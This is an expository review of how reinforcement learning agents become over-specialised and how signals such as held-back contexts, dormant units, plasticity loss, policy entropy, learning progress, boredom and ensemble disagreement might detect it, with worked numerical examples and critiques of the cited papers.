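Held-back samples can show that a model has memorised its training samples, but not that it relies on a feature shared by every context in which the samples were collected. If an agent in the coloured-door mazes of Hüyük and colleagues had held back a tenth of its experience, the red door would have been at the north end in that tenth too, and a model that relied on colour would have passed the test perfectly. Dorka and colleagues likewise say that their method deals with overfitting to limited data inside one environment, not with overfitting to the environment itself.

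Held-back samples also come only from places the agent visits, so an agent that always takes the same corridor will test its model only on that corridor.

An agent could hold back whole contexts instead. With 500 Procgen levels, it might train on 450 and test itself on the other 50. In the hidden maze of Zisselman and colleagues, testing on held-back mazes would have revealed that the policy generalised poorly, even though it would have done well on fresh episodes in the training mazes.

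The precision of such a test depends mainly on the number of contexts. In the ordinary version of Maze, a PPO agent that tried 50 held-back levels once each would measure its 56% success rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is easily small enough to detect the gap from training. With ten levels it would be about 16 points, and recording more steps in each level wouldn't help much.

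Holding back contexts has drawbacks that holding back samples doesn't. The agent has fewer contexts to learn from, and Cobbe and colleagues found that it may need thousands. It also has to detect where one context ends and the next begins, which is easy when a game loads a new level and hard for a robot wandering around a house. If it repeatedly uses the same held-back contexts to choose between settings, its choices will gradually fit those contexts.

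Even whole contexts would not have helped with the coloured doors, because the held-back mazes would have followed the same rule.

### Over-reliance on early experience

The other signals available during training come from the network, and most of them concern whether it can still learn. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) describe a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. In an extreme case, they let SAC collect 100 data points with a simulated four-legged robot, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then returned to normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered almost a million steps later.

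In another experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step did poorly. The researchers then gave its stored experience to an identical agent with a fresh network, which improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected good enough data but was unable to learn from it.

This suggests a direct but compute-intensive check, in which an agent trains a fresh network on its stored experience and tests whether it overtakes the old one. Nikishin and colleagues skip this check and reset part or all of the network at fixed intervals, keeping the stored experience. On the Control Suite, this raised SAC's score from 501 to 656. In a task where SAC already did well, resets did not help much, though the agent recovered from each one within a few thousand steps.

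A high update-to-data ratio makes over-reliance on early data worse. *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* (2023) contrasts this with supervised learning, where extra updates just mean more passes over the same data. The paper notes that an agent's stored data change as its policy changes, so an agent that has fitted the early data too closely may be unable to learn from later data.

### Inactive units

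A cheaper check looks at the units of the network, each of which computes one number from its inputs. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each unit a score:

score = (the unit's average activation) / (the average for all units in its layer)

A unit's score is its average absolute activation over many inputs, divided by the average for its layer. The unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. For example, a unit that averages 0.02 in a layer that averages 0.5 has a score of 0.04, so it is dormant at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.025.

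In DQN, an agent that learns a Q-function to play Atari games, the share of dormant units rose steadily during training. To find out why, the experimenters trained a network to classify images. The number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed and rose when the labels were shuffled during training, with a sharp jump at each shuffle. A DQN agent's targets also change throughout training, because it computes them from its own changing estimates.

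The researchers also removed units as they went dormant, and the agent played just as well without them. An agent can therefore be good at its current task with much of its network inactive. But a network with many dormant units had trouble learning something else. When the researchers trained one to imitate a better agent, it got worse as training went on, while a freshly initialised network kept improving.

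Sokar and colleagues reset dormant units by giving them new random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero, so each unit can start again with little effect on the network's output. This improved DQN's scores. Resetting randomly chosen units instead made performance collapse, which is good evidence that the dormancy score identifies units the agent can spare.

### Loss of plasticity

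Plasticity is a network's remaining ability to learn from new data. The most direct way to measure it is to train the network on a long series of equally difficult tasks and check whether it learns the later ones as well as the early ones.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish thousands of pairs of image categories, one pair after another. A network might first learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear network.

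They found the same in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant learned to walk with PPO while the experimenters changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. It did well until the first change, then did worse and worse. When they kept the friction constant, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. By then most of the network's units were dormant, and its stable rank, which measures how much variety the units provide, had fallen sharply.

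Dropout and normalisation, two of the usual defences against overfitting, increased the loss of plasticity, while a penalty on large weights often reduced it. A designer who adds dropout to stop an agent from memorising its first environment may therefore leave it less able to learn the next one.

### Do these measures predict failure to adapt?

A measure is useful for monitoring only if it changes before the agent fails. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) reports such a measure, based on the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the error curves as the network's weights move in each direction. When the curvature is close to zero in most directions, gradient descent, the usual training method, makes little progress. In the paper's image tasks, a standard network had clearly non-zero curvature in many directions at the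 start of task 50 but in only a few at the start of task 300, and this decline preceded the failure to learn. An agent could in principle compute the measure as soon as it had some data from a new task, before training on it.

The simpler measures are less dependable. *PRIME* (2026) trained drones to provide emergency communications. With a standard algorithm, the share of dormant units rose to about 40–45% even though the task never changed, compared with 10–18% for a method that resets units. But the standard algorithm also had a higher feature rank, about 9–10 against 7, although its policy was no better. A monitor that treated high rank as a sign of health would have selected the wrong network. The researchers think that noise from dormant units inflated the rank.

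*Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) compared several measures on the same training runs. Effective rank, a measure of variety, ranked the methods correctly on the series of image pairs. On another image task, in which the network gradually learns more categories, effective rank no longer agreed with a measure based on the size of the weights.

Researchers disagree even about how to define an inactive unit. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) argues that activation measures a unit's current response rather than its ability to adapt, and proposes measuring gradients, which determine how much training would change the unit. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) found that repair methods for groups of agents worked better when they selected "stagnant" units instead of dormant ones. This shows which units are worth repairing, but not that counting them would predict a failure. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity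 in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its plasticity measures only as correlative indicators.

Even a perfect measure of plasticity would not reveal an over-specialised model. In the two-door rooms, an agent with a fully plastic network may have learned to follow colour when only position matters, while another may have lost all ability to learn after correctly learning to go left. Plasticity affects how quickly an agent can correct its model once it discovers that the model is wrong.

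### Entropy in language models

Policy entropy costs almost nothing to compute. It measures how widely a policy spreads its choices:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all actions. With natural logarithms, a policy that chooses evenly between two actions has an entropy of 0.69, and one that chooses the first 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06.

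Researchers watch entropy closely in language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answer, and the model earns a reward if the answer is right. Its actions are the pieces of text it writes. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues (2025) observed entropy falling throughout such training. They relate the fall to a covariance between how probable a choice already is and how much the update raises its probability. On this account, entropy falls when training mainly strengthens what the model already tends to do.

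Entropy often falls as reward rises, but it doesn't determine the reward. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. Its entropy is 0.67, which falls to 0.33 if training raises its accuracy to 90%. A model that is right only 10% of the time has the same entropy, because it is just as confident in the wrong answer.

### Does the training narrow what a model can solve?

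A model could become more accurate on average while losing the ability to solve some problems at all. To find out, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one can solve only A.

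Yue and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reversal, which appeared across algorithms, model families and subject areas, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach but does not give it new abilities. *PAEC* (2026) states the finding more cautiously, saying that with many attempts, trained models can be comparable to or worse than their originals, though perhaps only in some settings.

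Others disagree about the cause and about whether narrowing is inevitable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) summarises a reply by Liu and colleagues, who argue that longer training extends what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the original. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the decline at 256 attempts to overtraining. It tracked individual problems and found that the model became able to solve some new ones but lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Restricting training updates to problems on which the model had failed all eight practice attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's level on both benchmarks. Updates on problems the model already solved more often could cause larger declines.

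That experiment is strong evidence that narrowing depends on what the model practises, but weaker evidence of new abilities. A model with a 1 in 5,000 chance of solving a problem has only about a 5% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the chance per attempt rises to 1 in 50, the model will almost certainly succeed at least once. The problem then counts as newly solvable on this test, even though the model could always produce the answer. Both sides could therefore be right about the same training run.

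Low entropy on its own is a sign of confidence. A model that always gives the same correct answer to an easy sum has lost nothing by abandoning the alternatives. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* therefore recommends preserving entropy on problems at the edge of the model's ability and letting it fall on easy ones. In the drone experiments, entropy fell similarly for both methods even though one had far more dormant units, so entropy didn't reveal their difference in plasticity either.

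Whether a confident model is over-specialised depends on what it will face next. Ghosh and colleagues' clothing agent was confident in its first guess, which was harmless on familiar pictures but hurt its performance on new ones. A language model could test itself by making many attempts at held-back problems, but the test would reveal over-specialisation only if some of those problems needed an approach the model had stopped using.

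## Learning progress and boredom

An agent can use its prediction error to decide where to go next, as well as to judge its model. The simplest way is to make the error an intrinsic reward:

r_intrinsic = ‖o′ − ô′‖²

Here o′ is the next observation and ô′ is the world model's prediction of it. The agent then seeks out situations that its model predicts badly, which are often the ones where it has the most to learn. This is useful when the task's own reward is rare, as in a maze where the only reward is at the exit.

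### The noisy television

A reward for surprise fails when the environment contains something random. Suppose a maze has a television that shows a new pattern of static at every step. With practice, the agent's prediction error in a corridor falls from 0.60 to 0.05, but its error in front of the television stays at 0.60 forever. The television now gives 12 times as much reward as the corridor, so the agent stops exploring and watches it.

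Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) credits the name to Burda and colleagues (2018) and describes two versions. The television may already be on in one part of the environment, or the agent may hold a remote control that produces random images whenever it presses a button, so it can distract itself anywhere.

The agent's uncertainty about the static is aleatoric, so watching more of it teaches the agent nothing. Some methods estimate how much of the prediction error is noise and subtract it, and others reward the agent for disagreement between several models instead of for error. Hou and colleagues argue that such methods often need a lot of data before they can filter out noise, so the agent wastes much of its early exploration.

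### Rewarding improvement

In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent when its model improves. If L is the model's error on some experience, the reward is the learning progress:

r_intrinsic = L(old model) − L(new model)

If the agent's error in the corridor falls from 0.60 to 0.20, then to 0.05, and then stays there, its reward is 0.40, then 0.15, then zero. Its average reward from the television is zero from the start. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) summarises Schmidhuber's view that an agent should get bored and go elsewhere when its error stays low, because it already has a good model, or stays high, because the environment is too random to learn.

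The agent has to compare errors on similar experience. If its error is 0.50 in the kitchen and 0.10 in the living room, walking from one to the other makes the error fall by 0.40 even though the model hasn't changed. An agent that took this for learning could earn rewards by pacing back and forth. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan's version avoids this by measuring progress separately in each region of experience:

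LP(R, t) = ē(R, t − τ) − ē(R, t)

Here ē(R, t) is the average of the agent's recent errors in region R at time t, and τ sets how far back the comparison goes. The agent keeps separate error records for the kitchen and the living room, so it gets no reward for merely moving between them. Averaging also reduces the effect of chance in individual observations.

The result depends on how the agent divides its experience into regions. If one region contains both the corridor and the television, the static hides some of the progress in the corridor. If every square is its own region, the agent may have only one or two errors to average in each.

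### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues replace the regions with a second neural network. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), works as follows:

1. A dynamics model, which is a world model, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. The agent sees what actually happens and computes e, the logarithm of the mean squared error.
3. It stores the observation for training the dynamics model, and puts the error in a short queue together with the situation and action that led to it.
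4. At regular intervals, it updates the dynamics model. It also trains the second network, called the error model, on the queue, so that this network learns to predict the error of the *previous* dynamics model.

The reward is the difference between the error model's prediction g and the new error:

r_intrinsic = g(o, a) − e

For example, suppose the previous dynamics model would have had a mean squared error of about 0.08 in a corridor, and the new one has an error of 0.04. The reward is ln 0.08 − ln 0.04 = 0.69. In front of the television, the error model learns to predict the dynamics model's large error, so the reward averages about zero, though it varies slightly from frame to frame.

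Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the proportion by which the error falls. Halving an error of 0.0002 earns as much as halving an error of 0.8, so an agent could earn large rewards for improving a model that is already very good.

The agent also measures each error before it trains on that observation, so memorising past observations doesn't reduce the measured error unless it helps to predict later ones. Like an error on held-back experience, this error shows only how well the model predicts the environment the agent is already in.

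### Tests with and without noise

The first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, while an image of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward fell to zero in both cases after about 150 training steps. AMA, which subtracts an estimate of the noise, took about 400 steps and until then gave different rewards in the two cases. EDT, which rewards situations unlike those earlier in the same episode, continued to reward the random digits more.

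In the second test, agents explored a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. One version had no noise, one had a wall that displayed random pixels, and one replaced the agent's view with a random photograph whenever the agent chose to stand still. LPM visited the most places in both noisy versions, with 1,434 for the noisy wall and 1,340 for the photographs. In the version without noise, EDT visited the most, with 1,276. LPM visited about 1,269 places in that version, as implied by its average of 1,347.6 over all three.

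In a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, LPM had a clearer disadvantage without noise. It covered 76.5% of the possible states, fifth among seven methods, while an agent rewarded for disagreement between models covered 91.2%. When the experimenters added an action that produced random observations, LPM's coverage fell to 67.0% and the disagreement agent's to 61.0%. LPM's lead under noise is uncertain because each method had only five runs and LPM's results had a spread of almost 15 points.

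On Atari games, where the agents also received the game's reward, LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. Adding random photographs lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, a method that rewards differences between situations, had the best score in Space Invaders without the photographs but scored zero with them.

Hou and colleagues also tested LPM on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards. LPM's intrinsic reward declined as the agent ran out of new things to learn. It jumped after about 20 million steps, but only once the agent had entered an area it hadn't seen before.

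These experiments are good evidence that rewarding improvement protects an agent from noise. They measured exploration and scores in the environments where the agents trained, so they don't show whether the resulting models would work anywhere else.

### Is the reward a monotone measure of information?

Hou and colleagues describe LPM's reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which is how far the data move the agent's beliefs about the right settings for its model. If the reward were monotone in information gain, data that carried more information would always earn more. Their Theorem 4.1 proves something weaker:

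r ≥ IG / c

where IG is the information gain and c is a positive constant. The theorem adds that no information gain means no reward, and that the reverse also holds under an extra condition. A large information gain therefore guarantees a large reward, but a large reward doesn't guarantee a large information gain.

A small example that meets the theorem's assumptions shows that the order can reverse. In it, c is 1 and an agent considers two settings for its model, giving A a probability of 25% and B 75%. The theorem's reward is the average log error under these initial beliefs, minus the log error of the best-fitting setting.

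- If the data give B ten times the error of A, the reward is 0.75 × ln 10 = 1.73 and the information gain is 0.59.
- If the data give A 10,000 times the error of B, the reward is 0.25 × ln 10,000 = 2.30 and the information gain is 0.29.

The agent receives a larger reward for confirming what it mostly believed than for revising its beliefs, even though it learns about half as much from the confirmation. The theorem therefore proves something weaker than "monotone" implies.

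The theorem also describes an idealised reward, which averages over every setting to which the agent assigns some probability. The algorithm replaces this average with a network trained on recent errors. The idealised reward is never negative, but the algorithm's reward is negative whenever the new error is larger than what the error model predicted.

Hou and colleagues use a second theorem to argue that the error model is necessary, because comparing the new model with a single earlier one could give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. The proof relies on an earlier model that fits the data better than the new one. But they choose the new model to be the best fit, at least approximately, and if it is exactly the best fit, no earlier model can fit better. The experiments support LPM better than the theorems do.

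### Four reasons for zero learning progress

Learning progress can be zero for quite different reasons. The errors in this table are invented:

| Situation | Error at four successive checks | Latest learning progress | Error in new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate and general | 0.60, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0.06 |
| The model is accurate but over-specialised | 0.60, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0.70 |
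| The agent faces pure noise | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| The model is stuck | 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |

Zero learning progress means that the agent's current experience has stopped improving its model. It doesn't show why.

The agent can narrow down why learning progress has stopped by looking at the error. An error of 0.05 rules out pure noise. If the error is high but a fresh network reaches 0.05 on the same stored experience, the old network was stuck, as in the experiment by Nikishin and colleagues. If the fresh network does no better, the cause may be noise, or the agent may lack something it needs to make the prediction, such as a memory.

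The general and over-specialised models have the same training errors at every check, as they would in the two-door rooms, so those errors can't be used to tell the models apart.

Learning progress can be high while a model becomes over-specialised. In the hidden maze of Zisselman and colleagues, a world model would get better at predicting walls as it learned to recognise the 128 training mazes. A learning-progress signal would reward the agent for each of these improvements, though none of them would help it in a new maze.

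### Learning progress over many goals

An agent can also track progress towards goals, by comparing how often it succeeds now with how often it succeeded earlier:

LP(goal) = success rate now − success rate earlier

Gaven and colleagues (2025) developed MAGELLAN, in which a language-model agent predicts its own learning progress over many goals. Predicting progress could take far less practice than measuring it. Measuring the change in success rate on 10,000 goals would take 400,000 attempts, with two estimates per goal and 20 attempts per estimate. An agent that has recently got better at watering carrots might instead predict that it would also improve at watering tomatoes.

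A success rate is easier to interpret than a prediction error. If an agent is making no progress on a goal, a success rate of 100% means it has mastered the goal and a rate of 0% means it can't yet achieve it. But the agent measures success only in the situations where it practises. If every tomato in training stands next to a watering can, a perfect success rate doesn't show whether the agent could find the can in another room.

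Predictions of learning progress could also be over-specialised. If the agent groups goals by a feature that mattered only in training, it will expect progress where there is none and neglect goals on which it could improve.

### Do people follow learning progress?

People seem to use learning progress when they decide what to explore, though the effect is modest. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a hide-and-seek game. Three cartoon characters took turns hiding behind a long hedge, and players clicked where they thought a character would reappear. One character's hiding places were very scattered, another's were predictable but often shifted, and the third's were in between. Players could switch characters at any time, and correct guesses earned them nothing.

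The experimenters analysed 55 people, who played 74 rounds on average. They fitted a learning model to each player's guesses and calculated learning progress as the fall in prediction error from one round to the next:

LP_t = |error at t − 1| − |error at t|

Players tended to stay with a character while they were making progress. An increase of one standard deviation in learning progress made them about 12% less likely to switch (a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96). When they did switch, they preferred the character with more expected progress (an odds ratio of 1.27). Novelty had a stronger influence on this choice (an odds ratio of 2.39), but its influence declined as the game went on.

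Players also got better at finding the in-between character and the one that often shifted, but not the one with scattered hiding places, which they liked least. An agent rewarded for learning progress should respond in roughly the same way to a noisy television, because it cannot learn to predict the random images.

The experimenters excluded four people for never trying a second character. The results therefore show more about how people explore once they have started than about why some people don't explore at all.

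Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Poli and colleagues describe a study by Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014) in which adults chose freely among 64 games. Their self-reported progress did not predict which game they chose next. They tended to move from easier games to harder ones and preferred games they hadn't tried. Self-reports may be a poor measure of progress, since people can misjudge their own improvement. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) concluded that people monitor their learning progress, and their study inspired LPM.

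### An agent that gets bored

Boredom can be understood as one way of using learning progress as a signal. When an activity stops teaching the agent anything, the agent values it less and does something else. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) built an agent on this idea in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*.

The agent has two models that predict the next state. The forward model P takes the agent's current action as an input. The meta-model Q doesn't, so it predicts from the current state and what the agent usually does. The researchers compare the pair to a child throwing a ball and a dog trying to catch it. The dog learns where the child tends to throw, and the child keeps the game interesting by finding new throws.

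The devaluation objective measures how far apart the two predictions are:

D = KL[ P(s′ | s, a) ‖ Q(s′ | s) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training the meta-model reduces D, which the researchers identify with boredom: the outcome of the action no longer adds anything to what the meta-model expected. The agent's reward is the amount by which D falls in each update:

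r_intrinsic = D(before the update) − D(after the update)

Suppose the agent can push a toy car left or right, and the meta-model initially assigns both outcomes equal probability. If the agent always pushes left, D starts at ln 2, or 0.69, and falls to zero as the meta-model learns the habit. The agent earns 0.69 in total and then nothing, so it has a reason to try something different.

A reward equal to D itself would not have this effect. Yu and colleagues argue that it would make an agent fixate on a narrow set of actions.

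The idea was tested in a simulated square where one point attracted the agent and several others repelled it, with no noise or task reward. Each agent moved around for 30,000 steps, then trained for another 30,000 steps on the data it had collected. The forward models were tested on states and actions drawn evenly from the whole environment, including places the agents could hardly reach. Each version ran 128 times.

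| How the agent chose its experience | Final prediction error |
|---|---|
| Boredom, as described above | 1.24% |
| Ordinary learning progress | 1.29% |
| Rewards copied from a bored agent | 1.30% |
| Random rewards that never changed in character | 1.63% |
| Random actions | 22.1% |

A model trained on evenly spread data, which no agent could have collected by moving around, had an error of 0.84%.

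The bored agents did significantly better than those rewarded for learning progress, but their error was only about 4% lower. The agents with copied rewards make even this difference hard to interpret. At each step they received a reward that a bored agent had earned at the same point in its run, regardless of their own behaviour. They also could not plan ahead, yet they did about as well as the agents rewarded for their own learning progress. The way rewards changed over time may therefore have mattered more than what they measured.

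This experiment is relevant to one cause of over-specialisation, which is visiting too few states. Agents that acted randomly stayed trapped near the point of attraction and learned very poor models of everywhere else. The bored agents explored widely and learned a much better model of the whole square. Yu and colleagues suggest that a novelty-seeking learner may also have a world model that generalises better, but they tested every model in the square where it was trained.

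### Boredom as the value of looking elsewhere

Boredom may depend on what else the agent could be doing. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, propose that it signals the value of exploring other options. An action is worth its expected reward, Q, plus the value of the information it provides:

total value = Q + VOI

VOI = Gain × Need

Gain is how much the information is likely to improve the agent's choices in a given situation. Need is how often the agent expects to be in that situation again, with later occasions counting for less.

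They illustrate this with two slot machines. One always pays 1 point. The other's payout starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 point at every step, with equal probability, whether or not the agent plays it. The agent begins by playing the steady machine.

The average value of the changing machine stays at 0, but the agent becomes less sure of its current value over time. After one step, the machine can't be worth more than 1 point. After four steps there is a 31% chance that it is, and after 16 steps a 40% chance. Trying the machine after four steps loses 1 point on average. But being able to keep playing it if it turns out to be better gains an average of 0.44 points for each remaining step. The test is therefore worthwhile if at least three steps remain, even though the steady machine hasn't become any worse.

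Experiments on people support the link between boredom and information. Geana and colleagues asked 25 students to predict numbers between 0 and 100. In some games, the numbers clustered around an average that the students could learn. In others, the numbers were completely random, and in a third type, the screen showed the answer in advance. Students were most bored when they already knew the answer, less bored when the numbers were random, and least bored when they could learn the average. Across games, changes in prediction error accounted for about 26% of the variation in boredom.

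In a second experiment, players could leave a game early. They stayed longest in the learnable games, although the games that showed the answer paid more. No one played any game for its full 100 rounds.

A third experiment shows that boredom depends on the alternatives. Forty people played the same gambling game for 20 minutes, knowing what they would do afterwards. Those who expected to watch an interesting video found the game more boring than did those who expected to count words in an article on mathematical typography. Getting bored couldn't make the video start any sooner, so the boredom reflected the appeal of an option that wasn't yet available.

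On this account, even an agent with a good model should sometimes get bored, because other options may have improved. But if its model is over-specialised, like that of the parcel agent that has ruled out side streets, it may not get bored at all.

### Boredom as a departure from a set point

Trudel, Risko and colleagues, in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, compare boredom to the signals that keep the body's temperature stable. People try to keep their mental engagement within a desired range, and boredom is one of the signals that they have left it. The range changes with the situation and with experience. Someone who comes to expect constant engagement may get bored easily because few activities meet that expectation.

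On this view, a task can be boring because it is too easy or too hard to make sense of. In one experiment, people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer and either won or lost every round. Those who felt they had very little control or a great deal of it were the most bored.

Both theories explain why a bored person looks for something else to do, but they differ in what ends the boredom. In Agrawal and colleagues' theory, it should end when the person finds an activity with a better combination of reward and useful information, while in Trudel and colleagues' theory, anything engaging enough could end it. Trudel and colleagues point out that bored people let their minds wander, take more risks, and sometimes choose to look at unpleasant pictures. An agent designed to maintain a set level of engagement might similarly keep itself busy without improving its model.

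### Would an over-specialised agent be more bored?

None of these studies shows that boredom tracks over-specialisation. Yu and colleagues link boredom to how predictable the agent's own behaviour has become, Agrawal and colleagues link it to the value of other options, and Trudel and colleagues link it to mental engagement. An agent could be very bored with a model that works everywhere, or fully engaged while learning the details of one maze.

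A direct test would compare agents that predict equally well in training but differ in how well they cope with new contexts. If boredom tracked over-specialisation, the agents with the narrower models would be more bored before they met those contexts. Boredom can't differ in this way in the two-door rooms, because the agent's experience is the same in both worlds.

Boredom can still prevent some failures by sending the agent to places it has neglected, but not when the misleading rule holds there too, as it did in the coloured-door mazes.

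## Disagreement between models as a measure of ignorance

A single model gives an agent a prediction for every situation, including those its experience has no bearing on. If the agent has several models, it can compare their predictions. If the models all fit its experience but predict different things in a new situation, that experience isn't enough to determine what will happen there.

Suppose a robot has pushed boxes weighing 1, 2 and 3 kilograms, which slid 9, 8 and 7 centimetres. One model predicts a distance of 10 − w centimetres, where w is the weight in kilograms. Another predicts 10 − w + 0.1(w − 1)(w − 2)(w − 3). Both match all three results exactly, because the extra term is zero at those weights. They predict 7.50 and 7.46 centimetres for a 2.5-kilogram box, so it hardly matters which is right, but 4 and 10 centimetres for a 6-kilogram box.

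Suppose a robot has two models that fit every box it has pushed so far but disagree about heavy boxes. Both have a prediction error of zero until the robot pushes another box, but it can compare their predictions about heavy boxes before it touches one. Disagreement is therefore a more direct sign of over-specialisation than prediction error, because an over-specialised model fails in situations the agent hasn't met, where it has no errors to measure.

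Neural networks trained on the same data can still make different predictions where the data has gaps, because they start from different random weights and go through the data in a different order. A set of models trained on the same problem is called an ensemble.

Disagreement is also less affected by noise than prediction error is. A model that minimises its squared error on television static ends up predicting the average picture, a uniform grey. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, point out that models fitting the same noise converge on the same average. Their disagreement then shrinks, although this can take a lot of data, while their error stays high.

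### Separating ignorance from chance

Some agents predict a range of possible returns for each action, described by its quantiles, instead of a single average. With two quantiles, for example, the return falls below the lower one a quarter of the time and below the upper one three-quarters of the time. An ensemble of such models has two kinds of spread, one between the quantiles within each model and one between the models.

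Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that separates the two. If θ_ij is member i's estimate of quantile j, then:

epistemic = average over j of [variance over i of θ_ij]

aleatoric = variance over j of [average over i of θ_ij]

Here is an invented example with three members and two quantiles:

| | Lower quantile | Upper quantile |
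|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Member 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Member 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Average over members | 4 | 10 |
| Variance over members | 6 | 8 |

The epistemic part is the average of 6 and 8, which is 7. The aleatoric part is the variance of the averages 4 and 10, which is 9 because each lies 3 away from their midpoint. The two parts add up to 16, the variance of all six estimates.

Jiang and colleagues mistakenly describe this total as the variance of the action's value, meaning how much the members' average estimates differ. The three members' averages here are 4.5, 6 and 10.5, and their variance is only 6.5. The formula for the epistemic part is still a reasonable measure of disagreement, since it compares the members quantile by quantile.

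With more experience of this action, all three members might settle on 4 and 10. The epistemic part would then be zero, and the aleatoric part would still be 9. An agent that explores according to the epistemic part, like the one Jiang and colleagues built, would stop exploring the action even though its results still varied.

The aleatoric part can include things the agent could find out. Suppose two levels of a game open with the same picture, and one is worth 4 points and the other 10. Every member will learn that both returns are possible, so the formula will count the difference as chance, even though an agent with a memory could work out which level it was in by exploring for a few steps. Jiang and colleagues consider not knowing the current context to be a large source of aleatoric uncertainty when an agent trains in many contexts.

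### Expected information gain

The agent can also ask how much it would learn from an action. It can't compute its information gain until it has seen what happens, because only then do its beliefs about the model change. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use the expected information gain, which averages over the outcomes the agent thinks possible:

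EIG = H[average of the members' predictions] − average of H[each member's prediction]

H is entropy, here the uncertainty in a predicted outcome. The first term is the total uncertainty about what will happen. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which member was right. Suppose two models predict whether a door will open:

| Model A's probability | Model B's probability | Expected information gain |
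|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If one model is certain that the door will open and the other is certain that it won't, trying the door will show which is right. If both give it an even chance of opening, the agent can't predict the result, but seeing it won't favour either model. The result also can't distinguish the models if both are certain that the door will open, even if it is locked.

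Caron and colleagues show that for an ensemble, expected information gain equals the disagreement between its members, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much several probability distributions differ. This relies on the ensemble representing the full range of models that the agent's experience allows. If a rule fits the experience but no member has learned it, the formula gives that rule no weight.

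An ensemble of a few networks only crudely approximates a full posterior. To see how much this matters, Caron and colleagues compared ensembles with Gaussian processes, a type of model whose uncertainty can be calculated exactly. In a chain of 50 states with a worthwhile reward only at the far end, the Gaussian processes explored only marginally better than the ensembles. This supports using ensembles to guide exploration, but a short chain gives the models few ways to learn the wrong rule.

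### Why an exploration bonus has to fade

An agent that receives a bonus for exploring pursues a different goal from the one its designer set. Suppose one route earns 10 points and another earns 8 points plus a bonus of 3. The agent will take the second route, which is worse, until the bonus falls below 2. Caron and colleagues therefore argue that the bonus should be large early in training and shrink to zero as the environment becomes familiar. A bonus for prediction error doesn't shrink to zero when the agent watches a noisy television, because the noise remains unpredictable.

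They prove that information gain does fade. As the amount of data grows, the gain from one more observation tends to zero, and the value of each state with the bonus included tends to its value without the bonus. The speed depends on how hard the environment is to learn. For one type of Gaussian process, the bonus shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1 / (2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions of the model's input, and α measures how smooth the environment's behaviour is. With d = 2 and α = 2, reducing the bonus to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data. With d = 8 it takes a million times as much. The proof is for data gathered at random, so an agent that chooses its observations well may do better.

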